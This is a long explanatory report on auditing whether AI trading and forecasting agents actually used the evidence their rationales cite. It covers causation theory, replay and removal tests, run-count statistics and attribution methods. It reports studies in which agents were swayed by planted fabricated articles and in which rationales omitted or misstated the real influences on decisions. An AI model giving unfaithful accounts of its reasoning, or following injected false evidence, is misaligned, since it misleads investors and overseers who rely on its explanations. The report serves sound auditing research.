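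Both approaches can credit evidence that the definition of use would not. Suppose the trading agent would have bought on either the price rise or the article alone. Removing the article would not change the decision, but NESS still counts it as a cause. An investigator who finds no effect can therefore conclude only that the decision did not need the article. Removing the price rise but keeping the article would show whether the decision was overdetermined or the article had no influence.

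Allowing too many changes would make almost anything a cause. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. The man would have needed the antidote to survive if the coffee had been poisoned, so the basic definition wrongly counts the antidote as a cause of his survival. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock therefore exclude changes that make the situation less normal than it was. For an agent, a cautious rule would allow removing evidence that was in the context but never adding evidence, such as a fraud rumour that would make a denial of fraud matter.

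Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of actual causation. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) calls the Halpern and Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but notes that they have been revised several times, and compares twelve formal definitions of his own. An investigator should report what happened each time evidence was removed, so that readers who prefer another definition can apply it.

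### One source that pre-empts another

In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. Philosophers call this pre-emption. It differs from the forest fire because only one of the two potential causes produced the effect.

Suppose an agent's search returns links to two reports of the same company's earnings. The agent opens the first, buys the shares and never opens the second. If an investigator removes the first report and lets the agent continue, it opens the second and still buys. The first report drove the original purchase, even though removing it doesn't change the decision.

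Halpern's solution is to add a variable whose value depends on which cause produced the outcome. In the bottle example, the variable records whether Billy's rock hit the bottle. For the agent, it records whether the unopened report ever entered the context, which the investigator can check in the log. The investigator can then remove the first report while keeping the other one closed, as it was in the original run. If the agent no longer buys, the first report drove the purchase.

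This second removal is an exception to the rule of letting later steps change. Blocking the replacement shows whether the first report drove the purchase in the run that actually took place, whereas letting the agent search again shows only whether it would have bought the shares without that report.

The NESS test has trouble with pre-emption. In a case Halpern takes from Wright, Pamela drinks poisoned tea, but David shoots her dead before the poison acts. The poisoning and the drinking seem enough to kill her, which would make the poison a cause. Wright replies that she also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern objects that the test never defines "sufficient", so it cannot explain why that condition belongs in the sufficient set.

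The log is less helpful when both reports are already in the context. The model might base its decision on only one of them or on both. Removing reports in different combinations will show that they are interchangeable, but it may not show which the model relied on in the original run.

### Size, further searches and tone

Some evidence changes only part of a decision. Suppose an agent would have bought 100 shares because the price was rising, but an article it cited made it buy 200. The article explains why the agent bought 200 shares instead of 100, but not why it bought any. An investigator who records only whether the agent bought shares will miss this effect, so the number of shares must be recorded too. Before running the test, investigators should define the decision to match what the agent's rationale claims the evidence influenced.

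Other evidence matters only because it leads the agent to look further. Suppose a search snippet mentions that the company has published its results, and the agent then opens the official filing and buys. The snippet passes the test of use, because without it the agent would never have looked for the filing and would not have bought. But if the investigator removes the snippet and leaves the filing in the context, the agent still buys. The snippet only led the agent to the filing, so a rationale that presents it as grounds for buying misdescribes its role.

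Checking each link in such a chain separately is not enough. In a medical example from Halpern, a doctor treats Billy's non-fatal illness on Monday, so another doctor does not treat him on Tuesday, when a second dose would have killed him. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's omission, which kept him alive, but Monday's treatment did not keep him alive, since he would have survived without it. Similarly, an article can cause a search, and the search can affect a purchase, without the purchase depending on the article. To test for that dependence, the investigator has to remove the article and follow the run through to the order.

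Evidence can also cause a decision without being the agent's reason for it. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens by accident. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go for that reason. Davidson's causal condition therefore requires the cause to work "in the right way", which philosophers have found hard to specify.

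An agent might buy a stock because a headline sounds cheerful, then cite the earnings figures beneath it. Removing the whole article would stop the purchase and seem to confirm the citation. One family of answers to the climber problem requires an action to be sensitive to the facts that are supposed to guide it, as the climber's slipping hand was not. This suggests a better test, in which the investigator changes the headline and the earnings separately. If the agent still buys when the earnings are poor and the headline is cheerful, but doesn't buy when the earnings are good and the headline is neutral, it used the article, but not for the reason it gave.

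### The same-decision test in American law

US courts ask a similar counterfactual question when an employer has both lawful and unlawful reasons for a decision. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, an untenured teacher, told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress. A month later, the school board decided not to renew his contract. When he asked why, the superintendent wrote that Doyle had shown a lack of tact, citing his call to the station and his obscene gestures to students.

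The First Amendment protected the call. A trial court found that the call had played a "substantial part" in the board's decision, partly because the superintendent had cited it in a letter, and ordered the board to reinstate Doyle with back pay. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough to justify reinstatement. If the board would have dropped Doyle anyway, reinstating him would leave him better off than if he had never made the call. The justices recognised that a dramatic incident might be on everyone's mind and make the board more certain of its decision without changing it.

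The Court divided the burden of proof. Doyle first had to show that the protected call was a "motivating factor" in the decision. The board then had to show that it more likely than not "would have reached the same decision" without the call. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply this test, and the board eventually won. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* calls the board's argument the same-decision defence. In a later labour case, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a similar burden to be placed on employers accused of unfair labour practices.

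The test is whether the unlawful reason changed the outcome, so it gives the same result as removing one article from an overdetermined forecast. If the gestures alone were enough, the board wins, even if the call would also have been enough. This makes sense for deciding whether Doyle deserves his job back, but less so for deciding whether the superintendent's letter truthfully explained why the board acted.

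The burden of proof should also fall differently when someone relies on an agent's citation. The school board wanted to show that a reason it had stated made no difference, while a developer who cites an article as the reason for a trade is claiming that the article did. It seems fair to make the developer support that claim, particularly since the developer usually controls the logs and can run the agent again.

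### The written reasoning and the unmentioned causes

Evidence can drive a decision without acting through the agent's written reasoning. After reading the earnings article, the agent might write that the results were good and buy for that reason. Or the article might make the agent more inclined to buy, while its chain of thought discusses only the price. In both cases, a later rationale that cites the article would be right about the cause, but someone monitoring the chain of thought would see the article's influence only in the first.

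To separate these routes, an investigator can remove the article but leave the original reasoning in place. If the agent buys about as often as before, the reasoning was enough to produce the article's effect. The article may still have been necessary, because the reasoning may repeat its contents. If the agent buys much less often, some of the effect probably did not pass through the reasoning.

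A good rationale need not include every cause. Halpern notes that people rarely call oxygen a cause of a forest fire, although there would be no fire without it. Likewise, the agent's purchase depended on a working search tool and cash, but few readers would expect the agent to mention either.

Some things influence a person's decision without being among their reasons for it. The philosopher Sandis describes someone drawn into a bakery by the smell of bread, and someone who buys a brand of rum after seeing an advert full of beautiful people on a yacht. The smell and the advert help explain what these people do, but the rum buyer's own reason is that the rum is supposed to be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* makes a related distinction between reasons that favour an action, reasons that motivate it and facts that explain it.

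A rationale can describe the buyer's reasons accurately and still leave out the advert. Whether that matters depends on what the reader needs the rationale for. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a government taxes sugary drinks partly because the tax will help reduce child obesity and partly because some ministers have invested in a maker of low-sugar alternatives. If the government cites only child obesity, it gives a good reason, and perhaps a real one, but leaves out what voters would most want to know. A trading agent's rationale has the same kind of omission if it doesn't mention that the display steered the agent towards whatever was listed in the top three. An investor who learned of this might stop trusting the agent's choices, even if every article the agent cited had also made a difference.

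## How to test for use by removing or changing the evidence

An investigator can test whether the earnings article drove the purchase of 200 shares by running the decision many times with the article and many times without it. The test fails if anything besides the article differs between the two sets of runs, or if there are too few runs to tell an effect from chance.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the context. Save the exact input the model had before it began to reason about the decision (here, the input to call 7), along with the model version, its settings and the state of its tools.
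2. Replay the context unchanged many times and record each decision.
3. Alter one item. To remove the article, delete every copy of it, including any quotation or summary in the agent's notes.
4. Replay the altered context as many times, with the same model and settings.
5. Compare the decisions on a measure chosen in advance, such as the share of runs that buy or the average number of shares.
6. Compare the rationales.

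Sarfati and colleagues followed most of these steps in their forecasting study. For a question with five articles, they made five prompts that each left out a different article, and a sixth with no articles. They also reran the original prompts instead of reusing old forecasts, so that they would not mistake the effect of a change in software or settings for the effect of removing an article.

To compare the reasoning, they measured how similar three runs of the original prompt were to one another, then how similar those runs were to the runs without the article. They counted the reasoning as changed only if the second similarity was lower than the first. They also recorded whether the reasoning named the removed article.

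The last two steps work together. If the agent buys just as often without the article and now cites the rising price, it probably didn't use the article it originally cited, unless another item carried the same news. If the agent buys less often and its original rationale never mentioned the article, the article influenced the decision without being cited.

Restoring the saved text does not always reproduce the original decision. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, with a fixed script in place of a model. They restored each of 24 saved states five times. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not saved the random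 number generator's position, and including it removed every difference.

An investigator should compare the unchanged replays with the original run as well as with one another. If the agent bought 200 shares but only 2 of 100 unchanged replays do the same, either the purchase was a rare outcome or the replay is missing something.

### The noise floor and the number of runs

The unchanged replays show how much the decision varies on its own, which is called the noise floor. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines the noise floor for each step of an agent's run as the standard deviation of the outcome across replays of the original action. The standard deviation measures how far single runs typically fall from their average.

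Suppose a forecasting agent estimates the probability that a central bank will cut interest rates. Three runs with a certain article give 0.70, 0.58 and 0.64, which average 0.64. Three runs without it give 0.52, 0.66 and 0.56, which average 0.58. The article seems to have raised the forecast by 0.06.

Suppose also that many earlier replays put the standard deviation of a single run, σ, at 0.08. If each arm (each set of runs) has *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

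SE = σ√(2/*n*)

With three runs per arm, the gap to expect from chance alone is roughly 0.08 × √(2/3), or about 0.065. Even if the article had no effect, the averages would differ by more than 0.05 about 44% of the time.

To plan a better test, the investigator chooses the smallest shift worth detecting, δ, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a true shift of that size. For 80% power and a 5% rate of false alarms, each arm needs

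*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

With σ = 0.08 and δ = 0.05, that is about 40 runs. The table shows how the test improves as runs are added.

| Runs per arm | Standard error | Chance of a gap above 0.05 with no real effect | Power to detect a true shift of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.065 | 44% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.036 | 16% | 29% |
| 20 | 0.025 | 5% | 51% |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.5% | 80% |

In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) argues against reporting any effect smaller than the floor measured in unchanged replays. But the floor has to match the comparison. A shift of 0.05 is smaller than the spread of single runs in this example, but 40 runs per arm can still detect it because averages vary much less than single runs.

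Sarfati and colleagues ran each prompt three times and counted any forecast shift above 0.05 as high impact. About 35% of the article removals passed that threshold. If single runs of their forecaster had a standard deviation of about 0.066, chance alone would produce that share. Chance shifts would also tend to leave the reasoning no more changed than usual, so they could inflate the count of 107 cases in which the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. Some of those articles may well have mattered, but three runs and a fixed threshold are not enough to identify them.

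Testing more articles produces more false alarms. If an investigator tests 20 articles at the 5% level and none has any effect, the tests will flag one on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so the investigator would test each article at the 0.25% level. Keeping 80% power then takes about 77 runs per arm, or 1,617 in total if all 20 articles share one unchanged arm. An investigator who tests only the article named in the rationale, and chose it before seeing any results, does not need the correction.

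The correction can change a study's conclusions. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) ranked 13 models by how well they repaired other agents' failed runs with a single replacement action. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained statistically significant after correction, so Canale and Soulis warn against treating the order as a reliable ranking.

Their study also shows how to control for the effect of restarting. After each repair they let the agent continue five times, then subtracted the success rate of a placebo, a restart at the same step with the original action. Otherwise the measured effect of a repair would include successes the agent would have had on a second try. They also dropped runs whose outcome was unstable under restart, which left 103 of 143. Dropping unstable decisions makes effects easier to detect, but the results then apply only to stable ones.

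### Five ways to change the evidence

Deleting an article is the most direct change, but others can answer questions that deletion cannot.

| Change | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the article | Whether the decision needed it | The gap looks unnatural, or another item carries the same news |
| Replace it with neutral text of equal length | Whether its content mattered, apart from its length and position | The replacement may itself be evidence |
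| Reverse its content | Whether the agent responds to what the article reports | The agent may react to bad news without having needed the good news |
| Mask the names | Whether the agent relies on memories of the company | Other details may identify the company, or the agent may lose track of which records belong together |
| Insert a planted article | Whether the agent follows such evidence and discloses it | The planted news may be more striking than real news |

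Deleting evidence can leave visible traces, such as a list numbered 1, 2, 4 or a search with no result, and the agent may react to the gap, for example by searching again. Sarfati and colleagues renumbered the remaining articles to avoid this. Mahale rejects removal because it puts the agent in a situation it would not normally meet, and instead replaces an action with another sampled from the model's own alternatives. This works for things the agent chose, such as a search query, but testing an article still means removing or changing it, because the agent did not choose what the article reported.

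Replacing the evidence with neutral text of equal length avoids leaving a gap, but text of the right length can still influence the decision. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which Liu and colleagues replaced most of the history of a repeated social dilemma with an invented record of cooperation, and one model's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. In the trading case, a replacement article stating that the manufacturer had not yet published its results would also be evidence. A report on an unrelated subject is safer, and trying several such reports shows whether the choice of replacement matters.

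Reversing the evidence often changes the decision more than deleting it does, but a large effect from reversal doesn't show that the agent needed the original evidence. Suppose the agent buys in 90% of runs with a good earnings report, 90% with no report and 10% when the report says earnings were poor. The agent responds to the report, but it did not need the good news to buy, so a rationale that gives the earnings as the reason for the purchase fails the test of use.

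Names have to be masked consistently wherever the agent sees them. *ReplayLens* (2026), a method for auditing how agents use records of past outcomes, distinguishes two kinds of renaming. If the investigator renames the options in both the history and the menu of future choices, an agent that treats names only as labels should choose the same option under its new name. Renaming them only in the history is a different test, because it attaches past results to different options. Likewise, if the investigator masks the manufacturer's name in the article but not in the order tool, the agent may not recognize that both refer to the same company.

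Planting an article tests what an agent would do with evidence it never had, so it cannot show that the agent used the evidence it cited. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), models asked directly about fake articles flagged 92% to 100% of them, but also flagged 46% of genuine passages. The models could not check events after their training, so invented and genuine news looked alike to them. In a control with fresh news, 17.4% of forecasts flipped. An investigator who plants an article should therefore compare its effect with the effect of adding ordinary new articles.

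An agent may also be more open about planted evidence than about real evidence. Sarfati and colleagues planted a misleading article in each of 489 questions, and the forecaster adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5% of cases. Its reasoning was much less open about the effects of real articles, although the two rates have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable. A forecaster that passes the planted-article test could still omit subtler influences.

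The item should stay in the same place in the context, however it is changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that when Chen and colleagues moved identical false claims from a model's own reasoning into a user message, tool result or memory, the rate at which the model explicitly corrected them rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. Moving an article from a tool result to the user's message could therefore change the decision even if the wording stayed the same.

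### Leave-one-out, groups and cheaper estimates

When an investigator does not know which items mattered, the simplest approach is leave-one-out, which removes each item in turn. One common score for item *i* is

*s*ᵢ = log P(response | all items) − log P(response | all items except *i*)

A score of 0 means removing the item did not change the probability of the original response. If removing it halves the probability, the score is about 0.69.

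For *m* items, leave-one-out needs *m* + 1 versions of the context. *Jevidence* (2026) applies it to models that choose from a list of options, and reads the probability of each option directly. One pass per version is enough because there is no sampling noise to average out. A model that reasons before it decides still needs many runs, since its reasoning varies between runs.

Leave-one-out misses overdetermination, where any one of several sources is enough to support the answer. This can make an answer drawn from the evidence look like one drawn from training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) includes a rule that uses leave-one-out scores to tell the two apart. If no removal lowers the response's probability, the rule attributes the whole response to training. When two articles report the same earnings, removing either one may not lower the probability,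 so the rule could attribute the answer to training even if the model knew nothing about the company.

Group removal, which deletes every item that carries a given fact, can correct the error. Removing all the articles at once, as Sarfati and colleagues did in their extra prompt, shows whether the agent needed any of them. If the forecast stays the same, the agent could produce it from the question, the instructions and the model's training alone.

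For long contexts, researchers have developed estimates that take less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses hierarchical attribution, which tests large blocks first and then tests only within the blocks that matter. It can also use a smaller model to choose which items to test. The smaller model may rely on different items, so the investigator should confirm the result on the model that made the decision.

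Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method that removes many items at once. It keeps or deletes each sentence at random and calculates how probable the original response is given the sentences that remain. After repeating this, it fits a linear model,

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*v*ₘ

where *p* is the probability of the original response, *b* is a constant, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* remains and 0 if not. The weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting method, called LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which suits the common case in which only a few sentences matter.

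In one ContextCite example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98. On three sets of summarization and question-answering tasks, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. Attention scores, which measure how strongly the model draws on each token as it processes the text, came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini, so a high attention score is weak evidence of use.

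The linear model works poorly when items interact. Like the Shapley value, it gives two articles about the same credit whether either one alone is enough to produce the forecast or both are needed. *TracLLM* (2025) also found that ContextCite performed suboptimally on long contexts. ContextCite requires the probability of the original response, which a provider may not make available.

ContextCite can miss the article's main effect on an agent's order because, when it scores one statement, it leaves everything the model wrote earlier in place. If the agent first wrote that earnings had beaten forecasts, deleting the article may barely change the probability of the order, because the news is still in the reasoning. Scoring the whole response avoids this but mixes the article's effect on the decision with its effect on the wording. ContextCite is therefore better for choosing which items to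 test than for replacing the full replay.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee that these methods lack. Its algorithm provably estimates all the leave-one-out values to within a chosen error ε using on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε evaluations, however long the prompt is. The guarantee holds only if interaction effects among tokens shrink fast enough as more tokens are involved. The researchers tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, by partly masking its attention to each token. An investigator who can only send text to a hosted model cannot mask attention this way.

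### Evidence, reasoning and activations

Changing the chain of thought tests something different from changing the evidence. If an investigator deletes the sentence about earnings from the agent's reasoning and the agent still buys, the agent did not need that sentence to make the purchase. But the article is still in the context and may have driven the purchase directly.

Steering can show that an internal direction affects the choice, but not which item in the context, if any, shifted the activations in that direction. To link the article to the decision, the investigator would have to change the article, measure how the activations shift, and then test whether that shift changes the decision.

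### When later steps depend on the evidence

If the article led the agent to open the company's official filing, an investigator can measure the article's direct effect by removing it but keeping the filing in the context. To measure the total effect, the investigator can remove the article and let the agent continue without the article.

Holding later results fixed while changing earlier evidence can create a history the agent would rarely have produced, such as one where it opens a filing it had no reason to look for. Mahale gives an example using an artificial four-step chain, in which a tool call follows an earlier retrieval 90% of the time. If an investigator changes the retrieval but keeps the original tool call, the agent would have produced that combination only 10% of the time.

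When the agent is free to continue, the altered run can quickly diverge from the original. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and let it continue. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28% of the time. The pages they reached had a word overlap of 0.52 (identical pages would score 1). Some of this divergence could be ordinary variation between runs, which is another reason to let the unchanged replays continue too.

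Comparing the altered runs with the single original run can make a step with no influence look decisive. In Mahale's chain, an early step doesn't affect the outcome, but the retrieval after it does. Redrawing either step and rerunning everything after it shifts the average outcome from the original by the same amount, because both reruns redraw the retrieval. If the investigator also reruns from the same point with the history unchanged, the retrieval varies equally in both sets of runs and the false effect disappears.

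Mahale's remedy is to reuse the original run's random draws in the later steps. This gives useless steps an effect of exactly zero, but in about one run in ten the decisive retrieval also scores zero because its direct and indirect effects cancel. A zero from a single run therefore doesn't prove that the evidence was unused.

Free continuation also needs tools that are safe to run again. A replay must not place real orders, and a new search on the live web may return news from after the original decision. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that can replace a tool's result, edit the history or sample an action again, then run the agent forward. Its demonstrations use simulated tools with reproducible results. For the trading agent, an investigator would need a simulated broker and an archive of what each search could have returned at the time.

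Deleting the article from the context may not remove all of its effects. If the agent had already cancelled another order because of the article, the portfolio would still reflect that cancellation. The investigator should restart from before the article arrived, or restore the portfolio as well.

### How asking for reasons changes the decision

An investigator may want to ask for reasons in the replays, especially if the original agent gave none, but asking can itself change the decision. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between risky options, such as one with a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing. They asked for the choice alone, the choice with a one-sentence explanation, or the choice with a brief mathematical one. Each model answered each version ten times.

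Asking for an explanation affected conversational models more than reasoning models. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to choosing the option with the highest expected payoff, but asking for mathematics often moved them back. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo3-32B-Think changed significantly when asked for mathematics.

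The study did not distinguish between explaining before choosing and explaining afterwards. Putting the choice first might not remove the effect, because the request for an explanation is already in the prompt when the model chooses.

In the replays, the investigator should keep any request for reasons exactly as it was in the original prompt. If the original prompt had no such request, the investigator can wait until the agent has placed its order and then ask for reasons in a separate call. This leaves the order unaffected, but the answer is a retrospective explanation. To find out whether the request changes how the agent uses the article, the investigator can run four arms, with and without the article and with and without the request. If removing the article changes the order only when the agent has to explain itself, the result does not apply to decisions the agent made without explaining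 them.

### When the model varies or no longer exists

Language models often give different outputs for identical inputs even at temperature zero, a setting that makes them pick the most probable token every time. Mahale reports that Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero that produced 80 different outputs. All the outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd.

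The main cause is that providers process several users' requests together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of this batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the choice between two nearly equally likely tokens. People who run their own models can prevent this with a mode in SGLang, a program for serving language models. With such a fix, the 1,000 runs gave a single output. Mahale warns that outputs are still not repeatable across different graphics processors or software versions.

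Hosted models may not even offer a temperature setting, as Shah notes. Exact replay may then be impossible, but the investigator can still compare how often each decision occurs with and without the article. The investigator should alternate between the two kinds of run, so that a change in the provider's service affects both equally.

Controls are needed even when a model always gives the same output, because deleting an irrelevant sentence might tip a close decision. Unchanged replays would show no variation, so any change after the article is removed would look like an effect of the article. The investigator should therefore make several harmless edits, such as removing unrelated items of similar length, and check that removing the article changes the decision more often than these edits do.

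Once a provider withdraws a model, outsiders may be unable to run the test. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to its retired models fail. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the company's commitment to preserve model weights and acknowledges that withdrawing models limits research. Preserved weights help an outside investigator only if the company grants access or runs the test itself. Replaying the context on a newer model shows what that model would do, which may differ from what the original did. If someone may later dispute a decision, it is safer to run the replays while the model is still available.

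## Results for forecasting and trading agents

Researchers have run removal tests on forecasting agents and cruder ones on trading agents. Changing the evidence often changes the forecast or the trade, but the agents' written reasons follow these changes only loosely. It is hard to say how loosely, because the most detailed study used a small model and few repeat runs, and most of the trading studies did not compare the agents' reasons with what drove their trades.

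### Swapping all the evidence at once

In *ForecastGym*, Tao and Li (2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions, repeating the searches every two days. Once the outcomes were known, they had several models forecast from the saved results. Switching from one service's results to another's changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, which was more than the spread between the models. What the agents read therefore affected their forecasts, but this comparison can't show which articles mattered or whether the agents cited them.

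Sarfati and colleagues found a much larger gap in their own data. Their forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the retrieved articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. Part of the gap may exist because questions are easier when the press is already discussing the right answer.

### Removing one article from a small forecaster

Sarfati and colleagues tested individual articles with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small forecasting model trained from Qwen3-8B. It answers open-ended questions, such as which court will hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. It writes out its reasoning, then gives a short answer and the probability that it is right.

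The researchers took the 354 questions that came with at least one news article and removed the articles one at a time, for a total of 1,303 removals. For each removal, they measured how far the stated probability moved and how much the reasoning changed beyond its usual variation between runs. The rank correlation between the two was 0.215, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the removals in the same order. Of the 460 removals that moved the probability by more than 0.05, 107 (23%) changed the reasoning no more than it usually varies between runs.

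With only three runs per prompt, some of those 460 shifts are probably due to chance. Sarfati and colleagues report how much the reasoning text varies between unchanged runs, but not how far the average probability moves between two batches of them. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports that two runs of another small forecaster, built on Qwen2.5-7B, differed by 0.06 on average on the same clean inputs. That is more than the 0.05 that Sarfati and colleagues counted as high impact. The two systems differ in many ways, so the figure may not apply to both, but it shows that chance shifts of this size are realistic.

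The stated probability also captures only part of the forecast. If removing an article makes the model name a different court with the same confidence, the measured change is zero. The three probabilities in an average may refer to different answers. When the researchers varied the randomness of the model's output, at most 66% of runs gave a question's most common answer, and the share was lower at the setting used for the removals.

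The measure of reasoning is also flawed. It scores how many words and character sequences two texts share, so it cannot show whether the model stopped relying on an article. If only one of forty sentences in the original reasoning discussed the article, losing that sentence would barely affect the score. The count of 107 does not use the researchers' more direct check of whether the reasoning named the removed article.

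Chance also affects this count, because the threshold for "no change" was the average similarity between unchanged runs. If no removal had affected the text, roughly half would have counted as "no change". Only 23% of the high-impact removals did, so the reasoning usually changed when an influential article was removed. Noise in both measures also tends to weaken the correlation between them, so the true correlation is probably stronger than 0.215.

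The experiment makes it plausible that some articles influence forecasts without affecting the reasoning, but 23% is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens. To improve the estimate, the researchers could run every original prompt in two more batches and count how often the batches' forecasts differ by more than 0.05 while the reasoning stays the same.

### Planted articles as stated reasons

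When Sarfati and colleagues planted a misleading article in each of 489 questions, the forecaster followed the article and cited it on 81.2% of them. On 14.7% it mentioned the article but resisted it, and on 2.5% (12 questions) it followed the article without mentioning it.

The researchers counted a planted article as mentioned if any of the three runs cited it. When runs are counted separately, the forecaster followed the article in 1,227 runs and left it out in 46 of them, or 3.8%. The forecaster therefore nearly always cited this kind of evidence when it followed it. But 135 of the 489 questions came with no articles of their own, so the planted article was the only one there and was hard to leave out.

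*One Fabrication Is Enough* includes an audit of rationales from the more recent models GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. Zeyu Zhang and Bradly Stadie had a judge model read the rationale for every stock forecast made with a fabricated article in the context. In a system that retrieves once and forecasts from five passages, 95% of the rationales gave the fabricated event as the reason for the forecast, but the decision (up, down or no call) differed from the one made without the article in only 60% of cases.

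The other 35% of rationales were not necessarily false. Many forecasts already pointed in the article's direction, so the article could strengthen them without changing the decision. Suppose a model predicts that a share will rise 0.5%, then predicts 1.5% after reading an article about a new contract. The decision is "up" both times, but the article accounts for two-thirds of the predicted rise. A rationale that cites the contract is accurate about the size of the forecast, and it misleads only if it implies that the model would have predicted a fall without the article.

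Some of the 35% may still be unused citations. To find them, an investigator would need to compare the size of each forecast with and without the article, over enough runs to rule out chance. In a related test, Zhang and Stadie found that fabricated articles moved return forecasts by a median of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.2 for genuine articles in the same position. This suggests the fabricated articles often affected the size of forecasts, but the test didn't match each shift to its rationale.

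Zhang and Stadie's controls show how much decisions change for other reasons:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding a genuine article, stock questions | 22% of decisions changed |
| Adding a genuine article, prediction-market questions | 17% of decisions changed |
| Repeating the run with nothing added, stock questions | 17% of forecasts that opposed the fabricated article's direction reversed |
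| Fabricated article in the archive but not retrieved, prediction-market questions | 5% of forecasts that opposed its direction reversed |

The first two rows count any change of decision, while the others count only reversals among forecasts that pointed the other way, so an auditor can't subtract one group's figures from the other's. The rows do show that some of the 60% would have changed without the fabricated article. The decision may therefore have depended on the article in fewer than 60% of cases, though the article may also have influenced forecasts that kept the same direction.

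Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the three models that wrote the rationales, also judged them, and one of the researchers spot-checked its labels. The labelling was fairly easy because the judge only had to recognise whether a rationale relied on one known event. A rationale that relies on several genuine articles would be harder to label.

### Internal signals and immediate answers

Sarfati and colleagues also looked inside the small forecaster for the influence of articles, using a probe that estimates from the model's activations whether its answer is correct. Across the 1,303 removals and 489 planted articles combined, the change in the probe's estimate had a correlation of 0.565 with the change in the stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction 83.6% of the time. In the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed, the probe's estimate still shifted by 0.065 on average, and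 it moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

The researchers compare the 0.565 with the 0.215 for the reasoning text, but the comparison is uneven because only the higher figure includes planted articles, which the forecaster usually followed. The probe and the stated probability are also both measures of confidence, so both may be higher in a run that happens to be more confident, regardless of the article's effect.

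The probe moved less in the 107 cases than in other cases with nearly the same change in the forecast (0.065 compared with 0.088). Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model processes the two kinds of case differently. The gap could also arise if more of the forecast shifts in the 107 cases than in the others were due to chance, with no change in what the model had taken from the evidence.

The probe, which the researchers call a "lie detector", estimates whether an answer is right, not what the answer was based on. An investigator still has to run the model with and without an article to connect the probe's reading to that article. The probe is more useful as a second measure in a removal test than for checking a single recorded forecast.

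The forced-answer results come from a larger, 32-billion-parameter model in the same family. For each question, the model had to answer immediately in ten runs and could reason first in ten others. The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets from another news source. The model's confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning.

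Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The written reasoning therefore often supported an answer the model would have given without it. The 67% figure may understate how often this happens, because reasoned answers vary between runs, so even two batches of them would not always agree.

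The model may still have used its articles, since they were already in the prompt when it gave its immediate answer. To measure how much of an article's influence bypasses the written reasoning, researchers could force immediate answers with and without the article. Sarfati and colleagues ran the two tests separately, on models of different sizes.

### Forecasts assembled one item at a time

Some developers have designed agents to record each article's influence while forecasting, so that nobody has to infer it afterwards. *LEAP* (2026) argues that readers cannot isolate the effect of any one item from an ordinary rationale, because the model reads everything together before writing an answer. In LEAP, the model looks at each item separately and reports how strongly it points to each outcome. A formula then combines these reports into a forecast. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026)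 takes a similar approach with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, starting from a base probability and recording how much each factor contributes.

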